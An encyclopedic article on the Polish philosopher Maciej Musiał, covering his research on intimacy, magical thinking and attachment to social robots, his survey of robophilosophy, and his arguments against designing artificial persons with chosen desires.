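# Maciej Musiał, philosopher of intimacy, magical thinking and robots

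## Musiał's career and research at Adam Mickiewicz University

Maciej Musiał is a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland. He writes about intimacy, magical thinking in modern societies and the ethics of robots. His main interest is social robots, which are designed to interact with people much as people interact with each other. His best-known work is *Enchanting Robots* (2019), a short book in English on why people come to treat such machines as if they were alive. The book brought him some attention outside the university. *RoboLove*, a news item for general readers from Science in Poland, reported that he expects more people to fall in love with robots and thinks the arrival of sex robots on the market may strengthen this tendency.

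### Posts, grants and publications

Musiał's early work concerned intimacy, by which he means the part of culture that regulates love, sexual relations, family life and friendship. Poland's National Science Centre, the state agency for basic research, funded this work under grant 2012/05/N/HS1/03338, including his 2015 article *Intymność dziś i jutro* ("Intimacy today and tomorrow"). The article starts from sociologists' accounts of modern relationships and ends with dolls and robots. Also in 2015, the Kraków publisher Universitas published his monograph on how intimacy is changing.

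Musiał, who by then held a doctorate, was principal investigator of a second project, under grant 2015/19/D/HS1/00965. It dealt with the immersive internet and social robots, linked by the close relationships people form in both settings. The main example of the immersive internet was the virtual world Second Life. According to the project's public description at the National Science Centre (NCN), almost a million people took part in Second Life, where some took university courses, some earned fortunes by designing virtual clothes, and some married. The description's examples of social robots were Paro, already used in the care of elderly people; the robot dog AIBO; the talking doll Hello Barbie; and the humanlike geminoids of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Musiał also wanted to know why people treat robots as living beings, and he proposed to look for the answer in culture as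 well as in the evolution of the brain.

Musiał was an assistant professor when Palgrave Macmillan published *Enchanting Robots* in February 2019. The publisher's note listed his interests as transformations of intimacy, new technologies and magical thinking, which closely match the subject of the second grant. By 2024 he had the habilitation, a degree above the doctorate that Polish academics earn with a further body of research, and was a *profesor uczelni* (university professor) at the Faculty of Philosophy. This post is distinct from the title of professor, which the Polish president confers. He gives the Faculty of Philosophy post as his affiliation in the 2024 article *Etyczny behawioryzm i zwrot relacyjny jako dwa przejawy antyantropocentryzmu* ("Ethical behaviourism and the relational turn as two manifestations of anti-anthropocentrism").

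His other publications on robots began before the book, with a 2016 conference paper on magical thinking and attachment to robots. In papers from 2017 and 2022, he considers whether it could be morally right to design artificial persons, hypothetical created beings with the moral standing of a typical human. In 2023 he published a criticism in *Science and Engineering Ethics* of the Irish philosopher John Danaher's account of robot deception. That year he also discussed the dispute over the moral status of robots in a chapter for a volume honouring the Poznań scholar Jan Grad, and he continued that discussion in the 2024 article.

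Moral status is the central term in much of this writing. Musiał explains that a being has moral status if it has moral value of its own that others must consider when they deal with it. He applies this idea to robots using two ethical traditions. In ethics based on duties, the question is whether we owe a robot anything for its own sake. In ethics based on consequences, the question is whether anything we do to a robot can be good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, for the robot itself. An ordinary car meets neither condition, so someone who scratches it may wrong the owner but not the car.

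### The Poznań theory of culture

Musiał approaches these questions with Jerzy Kmita's socio-regulatory theory of culture, which comes from Musiał's own city, Poznań. Kmita (1931–2012) founded the Poznań Methodological School in the mid-1960s with Jerzy Topolski and Leszek Nowak. From the mid-1970s the three developed it in separate directions, and Kmita's included this theory. As Bonecki explains in *Jerzy Kmita*, it identifies culture with a set of shared beliefs that guide and regulate what people do.

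The definition comes with a method, which Kmita called humanistic interpretation. To explain a behaviour, a scholar hypothesizes that the people involved hold cultural beliefs that would make sense of it. For example, if a villager sprinkles a field with blessed water every spring, a scholar might explain this by supposing that the villager wants a good harvest and shares with the neighbours a belief that blessing a field helps to bring one. The hypothesis may be wrong, and other things the villagers do will count for or against it.

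Pałubicka (2011), in *Opposition of Two Attitudes Towards World and Jerzy Kmita’s Conception of Culture*, treats two of Kmita's concepts, the acceptance of cultural beliefs and respect for them, as crucial to what it takes to have such a belief. Roughly, people accept a belief if they would endorse it, and they respect it if they act in keeping with it, whether or not they would endorse it. The distinction is useful for anyone who studies robots. For example, an owner who feels guilty about overworking a robot vacuum cleaner would probably deny that the machine can get tired. In Kmita's terms, the owner respects the belief that it can get tired without accepting it. On a theory that included only accepted beliefs, the owner would have to be confused or insincere.

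Musiał applies the theory both to owners of vacuum cleaners and to philosophers. In the 2024 article he interprets two rival views about the moral status of robots as symptoms of wider movements in Western culture, the retreat of magical thinking and its return, which he calls disenchantment and re-enchantment. He says early on that he will not try to settle which view is right. This is consistent with his method, since explaining why people hold a belief does not justify it. But he argues for ethical conclusions in his papers on artificial persons and on deception, and he raises several objections of his own in the article that introduces the field to Polish readers.

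### Robophilosophy and the 2022 survey

That introduction is *Wybrane problemy i stanowiska na gruncie robofilozofii i roboetyki* (2022) ("Selected problems and positions in robophilosophy and robot ethics"), published in the journal *Sensus Historiae*. Robophilosophy, as Musiał uses the term, is the philosophical study of social robots and of what their growing presence changes. A research team led by the philosopher Johanna Seibt established the term. It is also the name of a conference that has brought the field together every two years since 2014. IOS Press published a volume after each of the first four meetings. Sociologists, lawyers, anthropologists, programmers and engineers take part as well as philosophers.

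Musiał distinguishes two ways robots may affect people. They may change everyday life, for instance at work or in intimate relationships, and they may change how people think about robots, humans, and how the two compare. He adds that the robots in this literature are ordinary machines without consciousness, emotions or free will, which at most imitate the behaviour of humans and other animals. Whether engineers could build a conscious machine is a marginal topic here, though it is central to other debates about technology. When robophilosophers argue about robot rights, they are therefore mostly asking whether a machine with no inner life could have rights.

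The survey compares three books that Musiał considers representative of the field, though he does not claim they are the most important. The books are *The New Breed* (2021) by Kate Darling, who trained in law and economics; *Rights for Robots* (2021) by Joshua Gellers, a political scientist who also works on law; and Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019).

Darling's main idea is that robots resemble animals in most of the respects that matter, so people have already met, and largely solved, the problems robots will bring. Plough horses made farmers' work lighter and more productive without replacing the farmers, and Darling thinks robots should and will do the same. She considers mass technological unemployment a false problem because robots remain very limited, new occupations always appear, and humans decide what to build. She also thinks lawmakers can adapt the rules they have for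 dog bites, and even for bees, to a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. In her view, holding the robot itself responsible would be as absurd as the medieval trials of animals.

Danaher expects nearly the opposite. He thinks that machines will take over most human activities and that the great majority of people will be unable to find work. He worries mainly about the meaning of life rather than income, because he expects automation to produce abundance and a reformed capitalism to share it out, perhaps through an unconditional basic income. In his view, a small group will program the machines that shape the world, and everyone else will passively consume the results. People will also stop understanding a world that machines run and interpret for them, while their devices keep distracting them from anything important. Without influence or understanding, they will do and think whatever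 technology puts in front of them.

Danaher proposes two versions of a technological cure for this. In the first, people merge with machines to keep up with them, and might go on to settle other planets. He ultimately rejects this version, mainly on practical grounds, because enhancement is developing too slowly to soften the effects of automation and too little is known about the human body to rule out side effects. He prefers the second version, in which people move at least part of their lives into virtual worlds. There they could shape their surroundings, as Minecraft players do, and win achievements in games. There could be many of these worlds, each with its own rules and idea of a good life.

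Musiał finds both authors too comfortable, for different reasons. He credits Darling with tempering talk of robot revolutions, but thinks she takes her optimism and the animal analogy too far. Past automation harmed people and the environment, and its history doesn't guarantee that people who lose their livelihoods to a wider and faster wave will be spared serious hardship. This is a fair reply to a reassurance based on history, though Musiał doesn't estimate how great the harm was or is likely to be.

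His second complaint concerns intimacy. Darling regards the fear that robots will displace human partners and carers as moral panic. She argues that pets usually supplement human company rather than replace it, and that people who approve of therapy with horses have little reason to object to robots that help autistic children. Musiał answers that a sex robot has more in common with pornography than with a pet, and that Darling dismisses a large literature on whether relationships with robots encourage men to treat women as objects or weaken ties between people. Since he also describes the social effects of pornography as highly controversial, his comparison shows that Darling has left a serious dispute out of her book, but not that the pessimists are right.

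Musiał's point against Danaher is simpler and probably better. He argues that people who no longer had to earn a living would have far more time for lovers, family and friends, and could find meaning in those relationships. Danaher hardly mentions this, and Musiał suggests two possible reasons. Danaher may value intellectual and creative activity more than close relationships. Or he may expect robots to take over close relationships as well, since he holds that a robot whose behaviour is sufficiently like a human's deserves to be treated like one, and that real friendship with a robot is possible even if it feels nothing. Musiał also has doubts about the virtual worlds, where an avatar replaces the body and touch is missing. These objections don't refute Danaher's forecast about work, but if love and friendship can provide much of the meaning that work provides now, the crisis of meaning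 he predicts is milder and the case for moving into virtual worlds is weaker.

Musiał also compares Darling and Gellers on robot rights. Darling would grant robots some legal protection for the sake of humans. She does not want children to watch people abuse a robot that simulates pain, and she compares the protection with the respect people show to corpses. Gellers rejects this because it still treats the robot as a thing, though a privileged one, and keeps human interests at the centre. He looks for an alternative in environmental law, Buddhism, the outlook of indigenous peoples and recent philosophy that denies any sharp line between nature and culture or between the living and the lifeless. He finds even animal rights inadequate, because people usually grant them when an animal resembles a human or arouses human feelings, so the human remains the measure. He is more sympathetic to the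 rights of nature, which protect whole systems, but sees no good reason to stop at nature. Musiał calls the result an excellent exercise in thinking without humans at the centre.

Musiał then presents objections from others. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk consider the debate a distraction while people suffer real violations of their rights, sometimes in the factories that make technical devices. Vincent Müller criticizes the reasoning of robot rights advocates, who often start from the claim that nobody can reliably establish consciousness or suffering, even in humans and animals, and conclude that some other basis for rights is legitimate. That other basis looks arbitrary to their opponents. Musiał reports both criticisms without saying whether he shares them.

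Musiał is more interested in an unexpected likeness between Gellers and Danaher, who both deny humans a special place among beings but do so in opposite ways. As Musiał reads him, Danaher "disenchants" the human being by treating it as a biological machine with no essential difference from a robot. Gellers leaves the status of humans unchanged and raises that of everything else towards it. Musiał's 2024 article is about this contrast.

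## Intimacy, magical thinking and attachment to robots

Musiał came to robots through his earlier work on intimacy, a concept he takes from the sociologist Lynn Jamieson. In the 2015 article, he condenses his monograph's account of how intimacy is changing in Western societies and adds a forecast.

### From freedom to "cultural autism"

The article starts with the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who welcomes the changes. In his view, people are freer from traditional rules about whom to love and how, women are closer to equality with men, and same-sex couples meet with more tolerance. Contraception and in vitro fertilization have separated sex from reproduction. Giddens calls the typical modern bond a pure relationship. Two people enter it for what each can get from it, keep checking how it is going, and change it or leave when it no longer satisfies them. He also recommends it as a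 model for public life.

Other sociologists are less happy with this freedom. Ulrich Beck and Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim point out that much of the new equality exists only in law and in what people say they want, while society still largely assumes that women stay at home. When both partners want independence, they can end up competing over who gives up less of it. Zygmunt Bauman goes further and argues that people treat partners the way consumers treat goods, which they replace while they still work because a newer model promises more pleasure.

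Musiał supports the pessimists with narrower studies. The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild described a father who hired a firm, Family360, to help manage his family. The firm gave him tips, such as using his journey home from work to plan three topics for the family meal, and his family filled in questionnaires about his progress. Hochschild also analysed an advertisement in which a "shy businessman" offered hourly rates to a young, pretty assistant who would travel with him, iron his clothes, massage him and comfort him. She concluded that he wanted to have a wife without being a husband. Wojciech Klimczyk studied internet pornography and press articles about sex, and found that both encourage people to seek ever stronger sensations and reduce the partner to a source of them. It is hard to tell from such vivid cases how common the attitude is.

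Musiał concludes that people increasingly see the beliefs and wishes of others as obstacles to their own security, control and freedom. They can avoid these obstacles by treating a partner as an object, or by choosing an object as a partner, as some owners of lifelike dolls do. The dolls cost from a few thousand to well over ten thousand dollars, and many owners treat them as life partners. They say that they love and miss the doll, and that it loves them back. Musiał sees these owners as a few steps ahead of everyone else on the same road, not as freaks. Many of them say they want what most people in the West want, a close relationship that leaves them safe and free, and that a doll makes this easier.

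Musiał expects robots to appeal to far more people than dolls do, because robots respond. He relies on Sherry Turkle, who found that people of various ages and backgrounds quickly formed strong bonds with machines, from the early conversation program ELIZA to the robot Kismet. He also cites a brain-imaging study by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Nicole Krämer and Matthias Brand, whose subjects showed similar brain activity when they watched people and robots being treated violently or kindly. The author David Levy predicts that intimate relationships with robots will spread, and that the first legal marriage between a human and a robot will take place around 2050. On this evidence, Musiał thinks the first prediction is probably right. The imaging study gives it little support, though, because people can pity a robot on a screen without wanting to live with one.

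Musiał doesn't share Levy's enthusiasm. Turkle once hoped that shy people would practise conversation online and then use the skill elsewhere, but she later met American teenagers who wished they could talk face to face and could only chat and send emails. Other critics worry that someone who lives with a doll or robot that never refuses may come to expect the same of people. Musiał combines these worries in the idea of "cultural autism", a metaphor for a whole culture's loss of social skills that has little to do with the developmental condition. He argues that people who shut themselves in their own world now do so more or less by choice, but that social skills need practice, and people who avoid each other for long enough may lose the ability to come out. The diagnosis is his own, but he credits the term to the Polish philosopher Andrzej Leder, who predicted that the twenty-first century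 would be a century of autism, and the French theorist Guy Debord, who linked autism to capitalism.

He admits that the forecast depends on the strong assumption that present trends will intensify and people will passively give in to them. It also depends on robots replacing human company instead of adding to it, which Darling denies. Turkle's example of teenagers doesn't settle whether robots will do so, because those teenagers had replaced conversation with messages to other people, not with robots.

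### Magical thinking and its features

In his 2016 conference paper, Musiał asks how people can feel sympathy for a robot they know to be lifeless. A wish for a safe and undemanding partner may explain why someone would want a robot, but it doesn't explain this sympathy. He argues that people can empathize only with something they treat as alive, so anyone who empathizes with a robot must first animate it. Anthropologists and psychologists have long described animating lifeless things as part of magical thinking, and Musiał hypothesizes that empathizing with robots also involves magical thinking.

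In Musiał (2019), in *Magia awatarów* ("The magic of avatars"), magic means a way of thinking typical of what he calls primal communities, of children and of people with certain mental illnesses. He relies mainly on the account of magic from the Poznań school. The article concerns three features:

- **Animism** is the treatment of lifeless things as living beings. Members of some societies regard rocks or ponds as alive, and small children do the same with dolls and wardrobes.
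- **Metamorphosis** is the experience of really becoming something else. The standard example is the Bororo people of Brazil, who told researchers in all seriousness that they turn into parrots.
- **Syncretism** is the absence of distinctions that modern Western culture treats as basic, such as those between the mental and the physical or the natural and the supernatural. Someone who thinks in this way may tell dreams from waking life and still consider the dreams just as real.

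Musiał adds that syncretism among modern adults is secondary, meaning that they blur distinctions they have already learned, which children have not. His example is marriage in Second Life, which some people enter without knowing the age, sex or nationality of the person behind the other avatar. The psychologist Richard Gilbert found that some of them value these marriages more than their offline relationships. Musiał infers that they become someone else when they log in, and that they treat the other avatar as a person in its own right.

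Musiał doesn't think everyone in Second Life does this. Many people treat an avatar as a symbol or an extension of themselves and keep some distance from it, which he doesn't count as magic. The same distinction should apply to robots. A child who pretends to feed a robot dog, and would say so if asked, isn't thinking magically, but a child who worries that the dog is hungry may be.

Musiał and Malinowska's *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations for why people consider robots animate* (2022) discusses work by Gail Melson, Peter Kahn and colleagues with children who met the robot dog AIBO. Most of the children considered the dog inanimate, yet they tended to ascribe mental states to it and called it "he". On Musiał's account, the children understood that AIBO was a machine but also experienced it magically, as a living being. An owner who feels guilty about overworking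 a vacuum cleaner shows the same gap between belief and behaviour.

Other studies suggest that the gap is hard to close. In work by Turkle and colleagues, children who believed that the humanoid robot Cog was alive explained its failures by saying, for example, that it was tired. After the researchers showed them how it worked and let them control its movements, some children thought it was more alive than before. Adults can be just as reluctant to treat a robot as a thing. Darling and Hannes Gassert let groups of people play for an hour with Pleo, a robot dinosaur that cries and struggles when held upside down, and then asked them to attack it with an axe. Nobody would do it, even to save their own group's Pleo by destroying another's. When Darling threatened to have all the robots smashed, one person struck one. But people might also hesitate to smash a handsome vase in front of strangers,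 so the Pleo experiment is weaker evidence that people see robots as alive than the children's remarks about Cog.

### The argument of *Enchanting Robots*

The 2019 book, which grew out of the second grant, combines Musiał's work on intimacy with his work on magic. According to its description, he argues that robots enchant humans as possible partners because humans enchant robots by thinking magically, and that both processes are part of a wider re-enchantment of the modern world. The book has an introduction and a chapter on each part of this thesis.

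Chapter 2 is about robots enchanting humans, mainly sex robots and care robots. Musiał organizes the debate by who benefits or suffers. For the individual user, he considers security, autonomy and freedom, and positive experiences. Enthusiasts say that robots can offer care and companionship, relieve the loneliness and anxiety of people who struggle with intimacy, and perhaps teach them empathy. For society, he considers objectification, isolation and solipsism, which here means living as if one's own mind were the only one that counted. Skeptics fear that robots will reinforce unequal relations between people. Musiał also discusses solipsism as imprisonment, a worry raised in the 2015 article.

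The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. A lonely resident of a nursing home may be better off with a robot, even if a society that leaves its old people to robots is worse than one that doesn't. Musiał himself concludes in the chapter that people have become disenchanted with one another and see other humans as troublesome and nothing special. In his view, they imagine robots as having all the good qualities of humans and none of the flaws, which makes a robot partner look attractive by comparison.

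Chapter 3 is about humans enchanting robots. In it he reviews theories of magic from the late nineteenth century onwards and rejects the view that rational thought is useful and magical thought merely primitive. He uses syncretism as the main explanation for how people can empathize with robots and sense that they are somehow alive. He finds magical thinking in how people behave towards robots and in what scholars write about them, and he later makes the same charge against the relational turn. He also criticizes modern rationality for tending to exclude others and treat them as objects, and for contributing to the exploitation of people, other beings and the environment.

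Chapter 4 widens the argument to modern culture. The German sociologist Max Weber held that the modern world is disenchanted because people believe they can in principle master everything by calculation and no longer need to call on spirits. Musiał replies that disenchantment was never complete and that re-enchantment accompanies it. He uses the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's idea that rational and romantic attitudes to technology are two sides of modernity. In this account, re-enchantment compensates people for a lack of understanding, security and meaning. The short final chapter discusses the meaning of life under widespread automation and the possibility that robot design becomes a new eugenics.

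Sue Smith reviewed the book in 2019 for a blog of the medical publisher BMJ. She finds that Musiał avoids both uncritical enthusiasm and excessive skepticism, and she praises the result as sophisticated and pathfinding. In her view, he wants to understand how relationships with robots are possible, not to argue for or against them. Most of the review is summary, and she doesn't test the central thesis. She also defines magical thinking more loosely than Musiał does, as an ability to imaginatively confer human qualities on others. Her definition would cover watching a puppet show, even though the audience keeps the distance that Musiał considers characteristic of a symbolic attitude.

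### Magical thinking and biological explanations

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually explain attachment to robots by anthropomorphism, the tendency to give human qualities to animals and things. They regard it as an evolved trait that helped people avoid risks and quickly recognize allies, enemies and predators. It becomes stronger when an object moves by itself or looks human, but very little may be enough to trigger it. Aeon's *Ancient animistic beliefs live on in our intimacy with tech* cites a 2008 Japanese study in which residents of a care home were quickly drawn into social interaction with Paro, a simple robot seal.

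The biological explanation also accounts for the gap between what people know and what they feel. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer, and nobody calls that magical thinking. The children who thought Cog was more alive after they had worked its controls are therefore no harder to explain biologically.

Musiał and Malinowska argue that biology can explain where the tendency comes from, while the study of culture can explain why it is more common in some groups than in others. In Japan, for example, the Shinto religion holds that spirits inhabit everything, and comics and animated films often show robots as friends. They also discuss American soldiers who held funerals for Packbots, their bomb-disposal robots, and insisted on having a broken one repaired instead of replaced. Soldiers steer the Packbot by remote control, so independent movement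 can hardly be the whole reason for their attachment. Julie Carpenter, who studied the soldiers, points to the danger they lived with and their separation from family and friends.

Musiał and Malinowska accept that magical thinking probably doesn't have cultural origins, since it is common in small children. On this view, culture may strengthen or weaken the tendency but doesn't create it. The distinction is sensible, and it limits what Musiał can claim for the book.

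The explanation may also be circular. If animism is by definition a feature of magical thinking, then saying that people animate AIBO because they think magically only redescribes their behaviour. The hypothesis is informative if the features of magical thinking occur together. People who become attached to robots should then also be more inclined than others to blur the real and the unreal, or to respond magically in situations that don't involve machines. If they are not, "magical thinking" is just another name for anthropomorphism. Turner and Sobolewska, in *Mental Models, Magical Thinking, and Individual Differences*, suggest a rival explanation based on cognitive style. They argue that people can both analyse technology and relate to it as if it were human. If differences in cognitive style predicted attachment well, there would be less need to appeal to the state of Western culture.

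The claim about compensation is easier to test. If people turn to magic because they lack security and meaning, those who lack them most should animate robots most readily. The soldiers fit this prediction. Japan fits it less well, because Musiał and Malinowska explain Japanese attitudes by Shinto, a living religious tradition that people can follow without lacking security or meaning. The evidence that the Japanese have a special affinity for robots is also mixed. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed people from six countries, including Japan, and found the Americans least negative about robots. Musiał and Malinowska criticize this study for equating culture with nationality and relying heavily on students. These are good reasons not to trust the ranking, but the Shinto explanation needs better data too.

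A deeper, historical objection draws on Josephson-Storm's *The Myth of Disenchantment*, which argues that the familiar story of a modern world without magic is wrong because attempts to suppress magic failed more often than they succeeded. If magic never left, its supposed return needs no explanation. Musiał partly anticipates this objection in the article on avatars, which asks whether magic has come back or was always there and has only become easier to notice and accept, but doesn't decide. In experiments, the psychologist Eugene Subbotsky found magical thinking in the everyday experience of many Westerners who deny it, a result compatible with either answer. To show an increase, Musiał would need comparable evidence from different periods, which studies of people's reactions to new robots can't provide.

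His concept is therefore more useful as a description than as an explanation. It lets him connect AIBO, avatars and dolls, a link that researchers studying moving machines with faces would miss, and take seriously what the experience is like for the people who have it. But the claims that magical thinking is growing and that disenchantment is the cause remain conjectures.

### The forecast about love for robots

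Musiał partly bases his forecast that love for robots will become more common on this conjecture. He told Science in Poland that emotional relationships with "artificial intelligence in various forms" were already spreading, and that people increasingly see little difference between a relationship with a machine that simulates feelings and one with a person. He also thought that a world where robots have rights and people marry them was closer than it seemed, and that people should consider whether they want it. The news item refers to many surveys in which a significant percentage of respondents liked the idea of having a sex robot. Such answers are weak evidence about love, since someone may want to try a sex robot without expecting to become attached to it.

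The forecast also covers chatbots, which are programs that converse with their users and need no body, and social robots, which have bodies that move and can be touched. Growing attachment to chatbots would confirm what Musiał said about artificial intelligence in general, but it would not show that people were falling in love with robots. Nor would it clearly favour magical thinking over biology. A chatbot has no face and does not move, but it uses language, which is at least as human a trait. Musiał's account allows for love without a body, since he finds magic in the marriages of avatars and in the strong feelings some players have for computer game characters that no human controls. Levy gave a date for the first marriage to a robot, but Musiał gave neither a date nor a number, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

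## The ethics of designing artificial persons

An artificial person, unlike the robots that people grow attached to today, would have feelings, reason and plans, and would matter morally as much as a human. Its makers might be able to choose what it wanted. Since 2006, a small group of philosophers has debated whether it would be ethical for the makers to design it to want to serve us.

In his 2017 paper on designing artificial persons, Musiał examines how design affects the person designed, and in his 2022 paper he examines what it reveals about the designers. In both, he responds to a dispute between the philosophers Mark Walker and Steve Petersen.

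### Willing servants

Walker imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, that leaves the assembly line wanting above all to look after your two children and hurries to your house to beg for the chance. In a passage that Petersen quotes in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Walker calls this nanny a "happy slave". He argues that even though it is happy, its makers have robbed it of its autonomy, which he defines as the ability to choose a life plan and carry it out.

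Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends willing robot servants. He agrees that it is wrong to enslave a person made of any material, but he takes slavery to mean work against one's will, so a robot that wanted to do laundry from the moment it existed would not be a slave. His defense does not cover changing the desires of a person who already exists, which he considers plainly wrong. If the robot later tired of laundry, it would be free to go. The family that paid for it would no more own it than parents own a baby because they paid the obstetrician.

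Petersen's main argument is that nobody chooses their own starting desires. Evolution gave humans their appetites, and breeders gave retrievers their joy in fetching, yet a retriever really does want to fetch. Parents also go to great lengths to shape what their children will care about. To test whether deliberate design is any worse, Petersen imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order. Suppose that in the distant future natural selection produces humans who love nothing more than helping others. They would be as free as we are. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact physical copy of one of them today. If the copy were less free than the original, a person's freedom would depend on how they came into being, even when the result was identical.

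Petersen adds that a person must be able to reflect on its desires. Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, and an artificial person built to love laundry might reason itself out of doing laundry, though it would find this about as hard as Gandhi found fasting.

A critic may object that a life spent on laundry is a poor one. Petersen asks who is worse off for it. The launderer did not exist before it had its desires, and if its makers had chosen different desires, someone else would have existed instead. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. It may be worse to create a launderer *instead of* a sculptor, but Petersen thinks that adding a contented launderer to the world is no worse than adding a dolphin, whose pleasures are even simpler. He admits that his conclusion sometimes feels wrong to him, and he warns that people would have strong economic reasons to convince themselves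 of it.

Many people would object, following Immanuel Kant, that such a servant is only a tool. Epoché Magazine's *Is it Morally Permissible to Create AI Androids Merely to Serve us?* (2024) defends this view on the ground that every person has an absolute right not to be used merely as a means. Petersen replies that the launderer pursues its own ends while it serves ours, so nobody is using it *merely* as a means. This is a good answer about how people treat the launderer once it exists, but a weaker one about the decision to create it, because at that point the launderer has no ends to respect and its makers are deciding what its ends will be. Musiał objects to that decision.

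### Musiał's argument from Habermas

In his 2017 paper, Musiał borrows from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who opposed positive eugenics, the attempt to improve future people by selecting their traits. In *The Ethics of Designing People*, Danaher (2019) divides Musiał's case into one argument about autonomy and another about equality.

The argument about autonomy starts from a difference between design and upbringing. Parents may want their daughter to become a pianist, but she can usually talk by the time she learns of this wish. She can argue, refuse to practise, or come to love the piano for reasons of her own. The makers of a designed pianist fix its desires before it can object, and desires built in so deeply are harder to reject. Musiał thinks the same is true of bodily traits. A man who is shorter than he would like can blame chance, but if his parents had chosen his height,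 he would know that he was living up to someone else's expectation. A designed person is therefore less able than others to be the author of its own life.

The argument about equality is that people can regard each other as equals partly because none of them decided what the others would be like. A designed person depends on its designer in a way the designer never depends on it. It also differs from everyone who was born by chance. Others may rank it lower because it exists for a purpose, or it may come to feel inferior. Danaher points out that believers in a creator God already think of themselves as designed, but they think this of everyone, so being designed gives no human a lower rank than another.

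Danaher has three objections. First, he argues that being unable to trace our desires to one person does not make us freer. If evolution and culture shaped what we want, we did not author our desires, and the tangle of causes only gives us the illusion that we did. Second, he thinks Musiał's worry applies only to design for a specific end. He concedes that a person might be disturbed to learn that its makers had programmed it to want to do their ironing, but they could instead give it more intelligence, foresight and imagination than other people have and leave it to decide how to live. Third, anyone able to design a person could probably also reprogram one, so a person who disliked its purpose could have that purpose removed.

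The last objection is weak, because a person who loves ironing has little reason to ask for a cure, and its designers could make sure it never wanted one. The point about causes is much stronger, but it damages only the argument about autonomy. Equality concerns the relation between two people, and it matters to that relation whether one of them chose the other's desires. The objection about specific ends is the most damaging, because it narrows the case against designing people to one against designing them for a job.

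Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, takes a position close to this narrower one. He doubts Musiał's claim that a person loses autonomy merely because someone selected its desires in advance. He thinks autonomy can survive if the creator has the person's flourishing in mind and leaves the person substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. But he agrees that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy. He compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. A servant built to want whatever its master wants has no independent desires, and its makers disrespect it by designing its whole will to serve their wishes.

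Bales also rejects Petersen's appeal to nonidentity. A couple who conceive a child solely to sell it into slavery act wrongly, even if the child would rather live as a slave than not exist. Bales's argument gives Musiał's conclusion about servants a better foundation than the idea that nature, unlike design, leaves us free. But it doesn't cover every servant equally well. A servant that loves ironing for its own sake isn't guided by anyone else's wishes, so Bales would have to object mainly to its makers' reason for giving it that love.

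### Manipulativeness without manipulation

In his 2022 paper, Musiał considers the designers of artificial persons, building on an argument that Bartek Chomanski published in 2019. Chomanski concedes to Petersen that artificial servants could be fully autonomous on some accounts of autonomy, and that creating them might do more good than harm. He still thinks creating them is wrong, because their designers would show the vice of manipulativeness. He takes the concept from Marcia Baron, who developed it from Aristotle's ethics. A manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others will act as he or she wants. Designers of servants are manipulative in this sense because they narrow another person's options and disregard that person's ability to reason. They may have this vice even if nobody ends up manipulated, just as a person can be greedy without gaining anything by it.

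Musiał accepts this argument and considers it an important change of direction. Earlier contributors, himself included, had mostly asked whether design was bad for the designed person. Chomanski's argument concerns the character of the designers, who might also carry the habit into their dealings with humans and animals. An argument about character does not require a victim, so it also avoids the nonidentity problem. Petersen's example of the exact copy doesn't refute it either, because two identical people may be equally free even though only one of them had manipulative makers.

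Musiał extends the charge, which Chomanski applied to servants, to any artificial person whose desires someone has deliberately chosen. Ironing can illustrate the difference.

Musiał agrees with Chomanski that designers would clearly be manipulative if they built a servant that wants to iron as badly as a hungry human wants food. The designers would leave the servant with one realistic career and no strong desires of its own that might compete. The charge would still apply if they had chosen the piano or mathematics, since it doesn't depend on how menial the work is.

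Musiał also considers a worker designed to have only a moderate liking for ironing. The case comes from a later paper by Chomanski, who thinks it could be acceptable to make such workers for profit. Nobody owns the worker. It can learn other trades, criticize its employer, move to a different laundry or stop working altogether, and it develops interests that nobody planned. The company that hires it pays the designers, much as a football club pays the people who trained a young player. Musiał thinks the designers are still manipulative, though less so, because they earn money only if the worker wants to work and works well, and so they make it want to work. He thinks they would still be at fault if they weakened the desire further, because they would still have installed it without asking or explaining. He also calls their steering excessive because they could have avoided it.

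Chomanski had wondered how strong a designed desire must be before it shows its makers to be manipulative. He felt that a servant with an 80 percent chance of choosing to serve would still show this, but admitted that any threshold might be arbitrary. Musiał needs no threshold, because on his view every intentional choice of a desire counts as excessive unless nobody could be a person without that desire. But the word "excessive" then excludes very little. Designers who gave someone a mild curiosity about the world, purely for that person's benefit, would share the vice of those who installed a craving to iron. Danaher's proposal may escape the charge, since intelligence and imagination are capacities rather than desires, and Musiał leaves open whether the charge extends to other features.

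Musiał expects the objection that his definition makes all parents manipulative. He answers that parents can persuade and explain, which respects a child's reason even when it limits the child's options. He accepts that parents who only force and order are manipulative, because they do not respect the child's reason. Designers cannot avoid being manipulative, because they cannot explain anything to someone who does not yet exist.

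But parents cannot explain anything to a newborn either. They choose its language, food and company before it can discuss them, and some of the tastes it forms then will last. Musiał could reply that the child can reconsider later, but so can the worker who likes ironing. Designing a servant is clearly different from reasoning with a ten-year-old, but the difference between designing a mild preference and bringing up a baby is much less clear, which helps Petersen's case.

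### Persons with random desires

According to Danaher, Musiał had suggested at the end of the 2017 paper that the only ethical way to create an artificial person might be to specify none of its features. The 2022 paper explains how designers could do this for desires. They could install none and let the person acquire them through experience. If a being needs some inborn desires to be a person, designers could install those, since they would be unavoidable. Or they could let an algorithm with unpredictable results choose the desires, provided the algorithm is not itself a person, who would then be guilty in their place. One of the resulting people might still love ironing as much as the servant does, without anyone having chosen that desire for them.

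Musiał acknowledges that such people would be about as unpredictable and uncontrollable as humans. They would have their own aims, which might conflict with ours, and they would complicate our lives. To avoid manipulativeness entirely, the designers would even have to let the algorithm pick a desire to cause suffering, then hope that upbringing would restrain it, as it often does in humans. The reasons for making such people would resemble the reasons for having children, and nobody would build them as tools. Walker wrote that we should create artificial intelligence of this kind because we intend to love it.

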